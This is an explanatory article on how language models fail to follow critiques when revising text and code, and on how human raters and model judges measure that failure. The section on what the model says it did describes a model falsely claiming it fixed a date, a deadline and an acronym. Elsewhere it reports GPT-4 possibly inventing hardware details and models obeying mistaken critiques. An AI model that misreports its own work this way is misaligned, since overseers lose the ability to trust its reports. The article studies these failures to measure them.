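# How language models fail to follow critiques when they revise their work

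## What it means for a revision to follow a critique

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, in reply to a written request. Its first attempt often has flaws, so people write down what should change and ask for another version. Judging whether the new version makes those changes is harder than it sounds.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of critique and revision with four items: an instruction, a first response, a critique and a revised response. The first response is the *original*. The *critique* is a written statement of what is wrong with the original or what should change in it, and may come from a person, a second model or a checking program. The *revision* is the version that a model writes after reading the original and the critique.

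Most critiques contain more than one problem or request. Each is a *critique point*, and a model can satisfy one point while failing another. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) breaks users' edit requests into units of this size, each pairing a target (the part to change) with the change to make there.

### Where models revise from critiques

In chat, the critique is usually the user's next message. Kikuta describes users who review what the assistant wrote, request changes and repeat until they are satisfied. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, sort critical chat messages into those that repeat or rephrase the request, those that point out an error and supply the correction, those that point out an error without correcting it, and those that ask for clarification. Some feedback doesn't concern an error. In one of their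 examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions that it should be vegan. The first recipe met the original request, but the revision can still satisfy or miss the new requirement.

Programmers work the same way with coding agents. An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by opening files, running programs or searching the web. The agent proposes an edit, the user responds with targeted criticism, and the agent tries again. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, call this loop the dominant pattern of agent use today. Criticism can also come from software. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a failed test or a compiler's error message describes what went wrong.

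Code review is a more formal version, in which a developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and reviewers comment on particular lines. According to GitHub, a person using its code-hosting site can mention the Copilot agent in a comment, and the agent makes the requested changes and then asks for a review. The comments may also come from a model. GitHub's *Easily apply Copilot code review feedback with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a button that hands several comments from an AI reviewer to the agent in one batch.

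Long documents go through similar rounds. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, study deep research agents, which search the web and write long cited reports. They define each new draft as depending on the question and all earlier drafts and feedback, so a late revision has to respect old requests as well as the latest one. *FilingLoop* (2026) concerns agents that revise corporate disclosures in response to review comments. A single comment may contain requests for a disclosure, an explanation and supporting material.

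Finally, developers train models on critiques. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), describes training examples that consist of an input, a critique of a first response, and the revised output. Song and colleagues train the model to produce on its first try the kind of answer it wrote only after reading a critique. In both cases, the model learns to imitate the revision. If the revision ignored the critique or dropped a correct sentence, the model learns from that too, unless a filter or a reward catches the error.

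### Why one quality score is not enough

Kim and colleagues argue that subtracting the original's score from the revision's does not show what the critique contributed. A capable model may improve the text in ways the critique didn't mention while leaving the criticised passage as it was. A sound critique may also lead to no improvement because the model could not carry it out. The researchers therefore ask a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, to look at the instruction, the original, the critique and the revision together. The judge scores whether the critique was valid, whether the revision acted on it, whether the criticised aspect improved, and whether the whole revision still fits the instruction.

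Don-Yehiya and colleagues separate the questions in another way. To decide whether a revision dealt with the feedback, the judge reads the request, the flawed response, an explanation of how to fix it and the revision. To decide which of two candidate revisions is better, it reads only the request and the two revisions. The answers can differ because the judge doesn't see the feedback when it compares revisions. If one version of an announcement is elegant but has the wrong date, and the other is clumsy but has the right date, the judge cannot tell which date is right.

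A low quality score can also make it seem that a model ignored a critique it followed. The model may do exactly what the critique asks and still produce something worse, because the critique was wrong or because the model damaged another passage while revising.

Whether a revision did what the critique asked and whether it left the rest alone have to be checked separately, because neither answer can be inferred from the other. *Adherence* is the share of valid critique points that the revision satisfies. *Collateral change* is any difference between the original and the revision that no critique point called for, whether or not it does harm.

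### One notice and five revisions

Suppose a leisure centre asks a model for a short notice to its members. The request includes the current price list, which gives the monthly fee as £24. The model writes:

1. The Eastfield pool is closing for repairs.
2. The closure starts on 3 March.
3. The work will take about six weeks.
4. Contractors will replace the AHU above the main pool.
5. The gym and the café will stay open as usual.
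6. Members can claim a refund for the weeks they miss.
7. The monthly fee will still be £24 when the pool reopens.
8. Please call the front desk with any questions.

The manager replies that the closure starts on 13 March, that the notice should give the refund deadline of 30 April, and that it should explain that AHU means air-handling unit, because nobody will know. These points concern sentences 2, 6 and 4 respectively, so the model has no reason to change the other five.

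| What the model sends back | Critique points satisfied | Other sentences changed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The same notice | 0/3 | 0/5 | Unchanged output |
| (b) "The closure will begin on 3 March", and nothing else new | 0/3 | 0/5 | Cosmetic edit |
| (c) The right date, and nothing else new | 1/3 | 0/5 | Partial application |
| (d) All three fixes, with the other five sentences reworded | 3/3 | 5/5 | Over-editing |
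| (e) All three fixes, but the fee now reads £42 | 3/3 | 1/5 | Regression |

The first two rows have identical scores, but a check that catches one can miss the other. A program that compares the two texts will catch an *unchanged output*. A *cosmetic edit* changes the flagged passage without fixing the problem, so the same program will report that sentence 2 is different even though the text still misleads members about whether the pool is open on 4 March. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives a programming example. A reviewer notices that a function accepts the quantity −3, though it should accept only positive numbers. The next revision merely reformats the line. The review comment now counts as outdated because the code it pointed to has changed, but the function still accepts −3.

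In *partial application*, the model may address some points and miss others, as when it fixes the date but forgets the deadline and the acronym. It may also address only part of a single point. In Alenezi's example, a later revision rejects negative numbers but accepts zero, so anyone who tests only the reviewer's example, −3, will conclude that the problem is gone. A revision of the notice could fall short in the same way. "Members can claim a refund until the end of next month" mentions a deadline, but readers would have to know when the manager posted the notice to work out the date.

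*Over-editing* means changing much more than the critique needs, even if the result is correct. Unlike the other cases in the table, it can leave the notice with no errors. For code, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, define it as a repair that works but changes more than the smallest fix requires. Tests do not catch it, because the over-edited program still does the right thing. But whoever reads the result has more to check. The manager could have checked three sentences but now has to check eight, because the rewording might have changed the meaning of any of the other five.

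How much a revision should change depends on what the person asked for. If the manager had written "make the whole notice friendlier", it would have been fine to change all eight sentences. Zhu and colleagues leave restructuring and new features out of their definition because a broad rewrite is intended in those cases.

The revision with the altered fee changes one sentence instead of five but does much more damage. This is a *regression*: the original met a requirement, here a correct price, and the revision no longer meets it. The number of changed sentences measures how far the model strayed, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from a wrong price. Making that distinction requires knowing what the original got right. The equivalent in code is an edit that makes the intended change but breaks something nearby. *SAFEdit* (2026) gives the example of a model that adds a parameter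 without a default value to a function, which makes existing calls to the function fail.

Some changes are necessary even though no one asked for them. If sentence 3 had said "We reopen on 14 April", moving the start of a six-week job by ten days would have made that date wrong too, and a careful model would have corrected it. In *ChartRevise*, Tang, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) call such a change a coupled update. They study instructions for editing charts, where a model that recolours the bars must also recolour the legend. A model can therefore do too little even when it has met every explicit request. *ChartRevise* uses the term "gratuitous change" for a change that is neither requested nor necessary, such as a rewritten title. It seems fair to count a coupled update as part of what the critique called for rather than as collateral change, but someone must decide in each case what the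 request implied.

### When the critique is wrong

Suppose the manager adds a fourth point, that the monthly fee is wrong and should be £29. The price list in the original request still gives £24. This is a *mistaken critique*, in which the critic calls something correct an error or asks for a harmful change.

If the model obeys the mistaken point and changes the £24 price, it still scores 3/3 on the valid points and changes none of the four sentences that the critique leaves alone. It gets the same perfect results if it keeps £24 and explains why, even though obeying makes the centre quote the wrong price to all its members. Obeying a mistaken critique therefore has to be recorded separately, which requires someone to establish beforehand which points are valid. It also produces a regression, though an unusual one, since a person asked for it.

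A model that rejected every awkward comment would be no better. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a correct answer because the user objects, without offering anything new, from correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. The two look alike from outside. If the manager had attached a newer price list showing £29, the fourth point would have been valid and the model should have followed it. If the model had never received a price list, it could hardly be blamed for taking the manager's word.

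Tayal and colleagues warn that a model which learns from full critiques, as in the training methods described above, may learn to follow them indiscriminately, including the incorrect ones. Review tools make some allowance for bad comments. For example, GitHub (2026) lets a developer close a comment by its AI reviewer as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". A developer may also choose "Won't fix" when the comment is sound.

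### What the model says it did

A model often returns a revision with a short message about it. Suppose it sends the notice with "The closure will begin on 3 March" and writes underneath that it has corrected the date, added the refund deadline and explained the acronym. This is a *false claim of a fix*, a statement that the model solved a problem when its work does not show this. The revision is the same cosmetic edit as before and still scores 0/3, but a manager in a hurry may read only the message and send the notice out. Alenezi argues similarly that closing a code review comment is an administrative act and does not prove that the defect is gone.

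A model can be right to leave a point open, provided it admits doing so. If the manager had complained that the refund deadline was missing without saying what it was, the model could not have known the deadline. Making one up might look like full adherence, but it would be better to correct the date, explain AHU and ask when the deadline is. *FilingLoop* gives its agents roughly this instruction, telling them to make every change that the available facts support and list what is still outstanding.

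### Deciding what counts

The fractions in the table are exact only because the example is so small. They depend on someone's judgment that the critique contained three points. If the manager had asked for "the right date and the day of the week", one person might count one point and another two, which would change the denominator. The fractions also give every point equal weight, though a wrong date will cause more trouble than an unexplained AHU.

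Graders often start from a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria for judging an output. A rubric for the notice could hold the manager's three points along with items that the original already met, such as the fee of £24 and the news that the gym stays open. The extra items let graders detect a regression. Chen and colleagues use rubrics to identify both the feedback that a revision incorporated and the earlier content that it broke, and they report the two separately.

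Even with a rubric, two people may read the same revision differently. Is "the AHU (ventilation)" an explanation? To find out how far raters agree, researchers often use *Cohen's kappa*, which removes the agreement that one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters each judge 100 revisions, each says "followed" for 80 of them, and they give the same verdict on 90. If they had assigned their verdicts at random at those rates, they would be expected to agree on 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, well below the raw agreement of 0.90.

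## How human raters judge whether a critique was followed

Most studies of revision use people either to grade the revisions or to check an automatic grader. What these raters notice depends partly on which texts they see, and just as much on how the question is worded. A rater with only the critique and the revision can confirm that a missing deadline has been added. To tell whether the revision made anything worse, the rater also needs the original, or at least the request it answered.

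### Questions for raters

The simplest method is to ask raters whether the revision addressed the feedback, yes or no. Researchers can also ask whether it satisfied at least one critique point, or have raters label every point. The table shows these methods applied to the leisure centre's notice, where the manager wanted the right closing date, a refund deadline and an explanation of AHU.

| What the model sends back | Addressed the feedback? | At least one point? | Points satisfied |
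|---|---|---|---|
| The same notice | No | No | 0/3 |
| The wrong date in new words | No | No | 0/3 |
| The right date, and nothing else new | No | Yes | 1/3 |
| All three fixes, with the other five sentences reworded | Yes | Yes | 3/3 |
| All three fixes, but the fee now reads £42 | Yes, unless a regression counts as a no | Yes | 3/3 |

A strict yes or no gives the notice with the right date the same score as the notice that didn't change. If raters ask only whether the revision followed at least one point, the notice with the right date scores as well as a complete revision. Labeling each point separately avoids both problems, but a notice can score 3/3 and still have the wrong fee. None of the columns show that the model reworded five sentences for no reason.

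Raters also need a definition of "partly addressed." In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), raters compared 150 review comments from AI and human reviewers with the code changes that followed. They used "partially addressed" only if the developer had fully addressed at least one item in the comment, so a partial fix to a comment's only item didn't count.

Researchers will only catch the damage a revision does if they ask raters about it. In *RINI* (2026), five people rated 1,080 revised research proposals, each shown with its original and the earlier work relevant to its claimed contribution. A repair counted as successful only if it resolved a substantive problem, added no new error about the contribution and kept the useful content. The raters also judged whether the research question, method and evaluation plan had survived. They didn't know which method had produced each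 revision, so they couldn't favour one.

A different approach is to show raters two versions and ask which is better, often without showing them the critique. Raters can then penalize damage anywhere in the text, as long as they notice it. A rater comparing two versions of the notice could reject the £42 fee, because the price list is in the original request. But a rater who hasn't read the manager's reply can't tell which closing date is right, and neither can a model judge that hasn't seen the feedback.

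### Early studies (2022–2023)

The first studies used models that are now several generations old, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest, but their rating designs remain more relevant.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, summarised 100 Reddit posts. Two of the researchers wrote feedback on the summaries, and the model wrote 20 revisions of each. A program then selected the revision closest in meaning to the feedback, since feedback often describes what the better text would say. One researcher read the post, the original summary, the feedback and the revisions, and judged how much of the feedback each revision incorporated. The selected revisions incorporated at least one point from the feedback 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions written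 without the feedback.

One of their examples shows how lenient that question is. A woman suspects that her boyfriend lied about visiting an old flame. The feedback told the model to stop calling him "committed". It also told the model to add that the visit came early in the relationship, that he had denied it when drunk, and that he had lied before, and to explain why she was unsure about raising it again. The selected revision did nearly all of this but left out her reasons for hesitating. It would have passed even if it had only deleted "committed".

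A year later, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) replaced the researchers with 31 trained annotators and simplified the question. Each piece of feedback now concerned only a summary's most important shortcoming, and raters judged whether the revision had dealt with it. The study also selected revisions differently, using a model to estimate how likely each of five generated revisions was to have incorporated the feedback. The top-scoring revisions included the key point 57.4% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a revision picked at random and 30.8% for revisions written without the feedback.

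Summaries written by people covered the key point only 74.0% of the time, even though the worker who wrote each summary had also written the feedback for the same post and so knew what was missing. The strict length limit may explain some of the misses. The rest may be cases where the rater and the writer understood the point differently.

The same study shows that preference is a poor measure of adherence. Raters preferred the revision to the original 63.9% of the time when the model had seen the feedback and 59.4% when it hadn't, a gap of 4.5 percentage points, compared with almost 19 on the key point. Raters also seem to have preferred longer revisions. The longest of the five revisions beat a random one 65% of the time, while the model's choice did so 56% of the time.

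In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) mainly used preferences to evaluate revisions. Their models summarised some aspect of a text, criticised the summary and revised it. In one example, a summary of a story's setting was criticised for not mentioning that the story takes place in a video game, and the revision added that the kingdom is in Minecraft. The researchers measured how often revisions made with and without a critique were preferred to the original. Critiques appeared to help large models, but only if the model first wrote several and kept the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best appeared to work even better. The results were noisy, and they concern only quality. In the main comparison, a model could also keep its original if it scored that version higher, which is sensible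 in practice but hides cases where it ignored a good critique.

*ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) uses real peer reviews of computer science papers. An expert took 196 reviewer comments and marked which edits in the revised paper addressed each one, using the authors' written replies to reviewers as a guide. A second annotator repeated this for 25 comments, and their agreement was 0.8 (kappa). The authors had addressed 78% of the comments, but only 43% through visible edits to the text. For another 28%, they had replied to the reviewer without changing the paper. A rater who saw only the paper would think those comments had been ignored.

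D'Arcy and colleagues then had GPT-4 write its own edits for 85 comments, and two of them compared these with the human authors' edits. They scored each edit for compliance: 1 if it argued with the comment, 2 if it met the spirit of the comment, and 3 if it did what the reviewer asked. GPT-4 got a 3 for 94% of its edits and the human authors for 68% of theirs. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 revised better. When a reviewer suggested using less data for training, the authors replied in the paper that their split was standard, which scores 1 but may well be right. When another reviewer asked for hardware details, GPT-4 named a type of graphics card and scored 3. It may have made that up, since it had been told to use placeholders or invent technical details it didn't know.

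The scale measures compliance, and the researchers deliberately left out correctness. They also recorded some habits that the score doesn't capture. GPT-4 reused the reviewer's wording in 48% of its edits, compared with 4% for the authors. In 21% of its edits, compared with 6% for the authors, it wrote that part of the comment would be dealt with later or that the information was elsewhere in the paper. The judges knew from the style which edits were GPT-4's.

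### The no-feedback control

A rater can confirm that a revision fixed the flagged problem, but not that the critique was the reason, because the model might have fixed it anyway. To measure the critique's effect, researchers also ask the same model to improve the same original without seeing the critique, and raters judge whether that revision fixed the problem. The critique's contribution is the difference between the two success rates.

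Don-Yehiya and colleagues built their experiments around this comparison. They had a model plant one error in each of 500 good answers to difficult questions, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. Because they knew the error, they could check the fix against a definite answer, which the summary studies couldn't do. They repeated the comparison with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real chats. A model judge graded all the revisions, and two human annotators labelled a sample to check its grades.

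The annotators saw the conversation, the feedback and the revision, and answered yes or no to whether the revision followed the feedback. Their instructions list four reasons to answer no: the model ignored the feedback, complied only in part, claimed a change it hadn't really made, or fixed the problem but severely broke something else. A revision that fixed the problem but did milder damage could still get a yes. The annotators didn't record their reason for a no, so the labels can't show how often each failure happened.

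| Study and model | Who judged | What counted as success | With feedback | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2022 | One researcher | At least one point | 72% | 15% |
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2023 | Crowd workers | The most important point | 49.6% | 30.8% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | Model judge | The whole point | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| The same, Qwen3-8B | Model judge | The whole point | 80.8% | 49.2% |
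| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, real chats, Gemini 3 Flash | Model judge | The whole point | 89% | 70% |
| The same, Qwen3-8B | Model judge | The whole point | 53% | 26% |

Gemini 3 Flash found and fixed 86.3% of the planted errors without being told what was wrong, and feedback added 9.3 points. Without the last column, nearly all of its success on these errors would seem to come from the feedback. The gain is still a good result because only 13.7% of the errors were left to fix, so the feedback led the model to fix at least two thirds of those it would otherwise have missed. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, in real chats, that minimum share is only a little over a third (27 points out of 74).

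The 57-point gap in the 2022 study should be discounted somewhat, because the 72% comes from the best of 20 attempts and the control was very weak. The researchers mention that InstructGPT often returned an exact copy of the summary when it had no feedback. The 2023 figures in the table are a fairer comparison because they compare a random revision made with feedback to one made without it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how much detail the feedback gave, using a smaller set of the planted errors. A bare "wrong" raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate by about 3 points, naming the problem raised it by about 6, and the full feedback, which also gave the solution, raised it by about 9. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were about 10, 17 and 32 points. So part of the benefit comes from learning that an error exists, even without learning where it is.

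### Tracing review comments through whole papers

In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated several rounds of peer review in which one model reviewed papers and another revised them. The reviewer's scores went up after revision. To see whether the revisions had addressed the reviewer's complaints, the researchers used a model to find comments in the first reviews but not the second for 22 pairs of original and revised papers. Two annotators then checked the relevant paragraphs in both versions. They set aside 56 issues that rewriting couldn't fix, such as requests for new baselines. The revisions had addressed 81 of the remaining 174 issues (46.6%).

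The annotators judged only comments that the reviewer had stopped making, yet more than half the time the problem was still there. The revisions probably addressed fewer of the comments that the reviewer repeated, so the share addressed across all comments may be lower.

Li and colleagues consider the 46.6% consistent with the higher review scores, but another of their experiments suggests that better prose may explain at least part of the rise. When a model polished 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Revision from reviews had raised the scores of human-written papers by about as much, for instance from 4.99 to 5.29 with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. The study had no comparison group of papers that the model revised without seeing the reviews, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from following them.

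### Where human ratings are weak

The samples are small because the work is slow. D'Arcy and colleagues estimate that processing one review takes about 30 minutes, and they measured agreement on their compliance scale with just ten examples. Li and colleagues used 174 issues, so chance could move their result by seven or eight points in either direction, and probably by more, because the issues come from only 22 papers. In *RINI*, each item got a single rating, which allowed the team to cover more than a thousand revisions but made it impossible to measure agreement between raters.

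Even experts have trouble judging long texts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators said they couldn't guarantee that a revision had introduced no regressions. The researchers also tried having people choose between two full answers, but gave up because the answers were too long for people to track small details. In *ARIES*, an expert who saw only the comment and a list of changes found 77% of the edits that addressed it, but about a third of the expert's picks were wrong. Saunders and colleagues found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in short summaries when they had model-written critiques to help them. Unaided raters presumably miss regressions too.

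Raters also disagree about what a vague point requires. In the human check by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors, where the feedback spelled out the solution, and 0.24 for real chats. A user who writes only "that's wrong" gives the rater no way to recognise the right answer. The raters in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* had similar trouble with a comment that merely suggested testing thoroughly, which leaves unclear whether one new test is enough.

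*Metag* (2026) gives the clearest measure of how often raters disagree. Pairs of annotators took 575 requests from reviews of scientific papers and looked for the edits that answered each one. They chose exactly the same edits in 37% of cases. They agreed more often on whether any edit answered the request (463 cases, or 81%), though kappa was only 0.369 because both usually said yes. A request entered the final dataset only if both annotators agreed on the relevant edit. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the ambiguous requests, so models are tested on clearer critiques than reviewers typically write.

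## How model judges score each point of a critique

Human raters are slow, so large studies usually leave the grading to a model judge. If the judge only answers "yes, the revision followed the critique", nobody can check its reasoning. Yen and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 work through each critique one request at a time to label just over 1,000 revisions.

### From critique to score

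The judge first splits the critique into requirements, each stating one point in a form it can check. Kikuta has published detailed rules for this step. "Make it shorter" gives one requirement, while a request to use Australian addresses, remove the numbering and provide 100 entries gives three. The judge may write down only what the user said. If a user reports that some code throws an IndexError, the requirement is only that the revision fix that error. If the judge also specified a method, it would fail revisions that fixed the error another way.

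Kikuta also checks the requirements by having a model reword the user's request without changing its meaning. The judge then tests whether the reworded request still satisfies every requirement. If it doesn't, the list probably includes something the user never asked for, and the model rewrites the list, for up to three rounds. This catches requirements that are too narrow but not ones that were forgotten, since a reworded request will satisfy an incomplete list just as easily.

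Feedback from several people needs more cleaning. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a model turns three evaluators' comments into a single checklist. It rewrites vague impressions as specific problems, removes repetition, and leaves out contradictory comments and bare opinions, such as "perfectly helpful". It also keeps a record of what it left out, so a person can check for mistakes.

Next, the judge decides which requirements are valid. Yen and colleagues' judge labels each one valid, interpretive, unclear or invalid, and excludes only the invalid ones from the score, such as a failed test that contradicts the task. Without this step, a model would lose credit for refusing to follow a mistaken critique. But the judge can also wrongly exclude a requirement that the model failed to meet. *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on professional design work, allows an exclusion only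 with an explicit reason, such as that the user has since replaced the request.

The judge then receives the task, the rubric, any earlier attempts and feedback, the original, the critique, the revision, and a line-by-line comparison of the original and the revision. It isn't given the name of the model that wrote the revision or the result of the benchmark's own grading. Each batch contains at most one revision from any series of attempts, so the judge can't use one attempt to infer what happened in another.

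For each requirement, the judge answers yes, partly or no, and copies a passage from the revision as evidence. A program can then check that the passage is in the revision. All 2,029 quotations in Yen and colleagues' study were there, so the judge wasn't inventing text, though it may have misread what it quoted. The passage also has to come from the right document. In *FilingLoop*, a letter saying that a company has amended its filing doesn't count as evidence, so the judge must find the change in the filing itself.

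Suppose the leisure centre's manager sends the three valid points and the mistaken demand to raise the monthly fee to £29. The model corrects the date, gives a vague deadline, leaves AHU unexplained and keeps the fee at £24.

| Requirement | Valid? | Evidence in the revision | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing date: change to 13 March | Yes | "The closure starts on 13 March." | Yes |
| Refund: give the deadline of 30 April | Yes | "Members can claim a refund until the end of next month." | Partly |
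| AHU: explain the abbreviation | Yes | "Contractors will replace the AHU above the main pool." | No |
| Monthly fee: change to £29 | No, the price list gives £24 | Not needed | Dropped |

The last step is to combine the labels. Yen and colleagues sort revisions by whether they satisfy none of the requests, satisfy at least one fully or partly, or fully satisfy them all. This revision falls into the middle category, but so would one that got everything right except the abbreviation. The share of requests satisfied keeps more of the detail. The notice scores 1/3 if only a full "yes" counts, or 1/2 if "partly" earns half a point. If the judge had kept the point about the fee, the score under the stricter rule would be 1/4, and the model could have raised it to 2/4 by misquoting the price.

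Yen and colleagues also count a request as satisfied if the original already met it and the revision still does. That seems fair to the model, but one redundant point in a critique can then lift a useless revision out of the lowest category.

In MR DRE, Chen and colleagues' test of report revision, the judge handles feedback on content by scoring each version of the report separately against every rubric criterion. It gives 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none, and a program compares the scores. A critique point counts as followed only if its criterion reaches 1. Any fall in a criterion's score, even from 1 to 0.5, counts as a break. For feedback on formatting, a judge reads the feedback and both versions together.

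### Settling on the wording

A judge's verdicts depend partly on how its instructions are phrased. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested judges on four model-written paraphrases of existing prompts, which people checked to make sure the meaning was the same. The judges' verdicts often differed between paraphrases. A researcher who kept rewording a prompt could therefore end up choosing the result.

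Yen and colleagues guarded against this by developing their prompt on a separate set of tasks. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each labelled 68 revisions, and the researchers changed the prompt where the two models disagreed. They stopped changing the prompt before the judge labelled any of the revisions used in the results.

Removing disagreements may not make a judge more accurate, however. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a test of a similar method, in which an editor model rewrote the parts of a rubric that five judges disagreed about most. On a set of graded summaries, the judges agreed more with one another after the rewrite, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the targets the researchers had set in advance.

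### What each validation tests

Two more studies help show how far to trust these methods. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a judge read series of failed attempts at a problem and decided why they failed. *SLR-Eval* (2026) uses judges to grade software specifications against lists of criteria. It involves no revisions, but its human check is the most thorough of the group.

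| Study | What the judge decides | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuta | Whether two edit requests ask for the same change | One person, 100 pairs | 93% (kappa 0.86) |
| Yen and colleagues | Whether a revision addresses none, some or all of the feedback | Another model, 165 revisions | 80% (kappa 0.73) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Why a series of attempts failed | Two people, 50 failures per task | 96% for o4-mini, 78% for GPT-4.1 mini |
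| Chen and colleagues | Whether a report meets a criterion | Two of the researchers, 60 verdicts | 95.8% |
| *SLR-Eval* | Whether a specification meets a criterion | Two people, 852 criteria | 89.9% (kappa 0.74) |

The percentages can't be ranked because the judges performed different tasks. Kikuta's judge has the highest kappa but is never given a revision. His study is about predicting a user's next request, so the judge compares the predicted request with the real one. Both are usually short, and matching them is probably easier than checking whether a long document satisfies a request. His result supports using explicit requirements, but it doesn't show how well a judge would apply them to a revised text.

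Kikuta also ran the judge three times on each pair and took the majority verdict. The majority verdict matched the human annotator's on 91 of the 96 pairs where all three votes were the same, and on two of the four where they were split. Four pairs are too few to prove much, but sending pairs with split votes to a person seems a sensible precaution.

Yen and colleagues' check is the closest to the task at hand, but it involved no people. Claude Sonnet independently labelled a sample of the revisions and put 80% of them in the same overall category as Opus did. That figure doesn't measure how often the two models agreed on a single critique point. On the domain reasoning tasks, which come with their own specialist rules, kappa was only 0.53. This may be partly because the critic in that setting wrote probing questions instead of instructions. If a critic asks whether the labels stay consistent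 throughout a review, it is hard to say exactly what change would satisfy the question.

Two models from the same company may also make the same mistakes. In *SLR-Eval*, pairs of model judgments agreed on 94% of criteria, while a single model judgment agreed with a human on 90%, so the judges seem to share some tendencies that people don't. Still, the two people agreed with each other on only 89.6%, so a model was about as good as a second human rater on that task.

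The gap between 96% and 78% in *Feedback Friction* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. GPT-4.1 mini was at a disadvantage because it had written the feedback and then had to decide whether that feedback was at fault. But the 96% may overstate how well o4-mini judges. Depending on the task and the model tested, o4-mini blamed between 63% and 100% of the failures on the model not following sound feedback. A judge that always gave this answer could agree with people quite often without reading anything. Kappa would correct for this, but Jiang and colleagues report only raw agreement. They also validated a verdict on a whole series of attempts, which is coarser than a verdict on each point.

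Chen and colleagues' check has a more serious gap, because it can't show how many broken criteria the judge missed. They took 30 criteria that the judge had marked as met in the original and broken in the revision, but none that it had marked as intact. Two of the researchers then said whether they agreed with each verdict, and agreement was 95.0% for the originals and 96.7% for the revisions. So when the judge marks a criterion as broken, it is usually right.

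Suppose an original meets 100 criteria and the revision breaks 30 of them, but the judge notices only 20. People who check only those 20 will agree with the judge on every one, even though the reported break rate is 20% instead of 30%.

The annotators also knew the judge's decisions, which may have made them more inclined to agree. Kikuta, by contrast, hid the judge's answers from his annotator. Looking for missed breaks would take much more work, because people would have to search long documents for damage nobody had flagged. Like Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators, they still couldn't be sure of finding it all.

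### The same error inside a broader rewrite

One way around this problem is to damage passages on purpose. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, altered one claim in each of 80 short passages. Forty of the changes made a claim sound more or less certain, as when "may" becomes "will". Another 29 changed how often or how widely something holds, and 11 changed how precise a claim was, for instance from "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A judge asked whether each new passage keeps the original meaning should reject all 80.

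Each altered claim appeared under three conditions:

- **Bare edit:** the passage is the same as the original except for the altered words.
- **Broader rewrite:** a model, Gemma 4 31B, has reworded every other sentence, with instructions to keep all the facts. The sentence with the altered claim is exactly the same as in the bare edit.
- **Rewrite with checklist:** the judge reads the same rewrite, but its instructions tell it to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and to reject any change in certainty even if the gist is the same.

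Because the altered sentence was identical each time, Kaliutau could compare a judge's verdicts on the same error in different surroundings. With each altered passage, the judge also saw two controls, one that only added a heading and should pass, and one that contradicted the original and should fail. The table shows how often each of the four judges wrongly approved the altered passage.

| Judge | Bare edit | Broader rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
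|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

The totals differ because some calls returned no usable answer. Among passages with a verdict in both conditions, the rewrite raised false approvals by 23 percentage points for GLM, 34 for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 60 for DeepSeek. No judge caught an error in the rewrite that it had missed in the bare edit. The checklist then lowered false approvals by 24 to 76 points.

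One original passage says that people often mistake familiarity for understanding, and the altered version replaces "often" with "always". When this was the only change, DeepSeek rejected the edit because it changed the claim. Without the checklist, DeepSeek approved a rewrite containing the same change, explaining that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift does not alter overall meaning". With the checklist, it rejected that rewrite and gave the change in frequency as a reason. DeepSeek had noticed the change both times, and the checklist made it treat the change as an error.

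This explanation won't cover every case. Only 26 of the 166 explanations for false approvals in the rewrites contained both the old and the new word. In the others, the judge may have missed the change, or noticed it without mentioning it.

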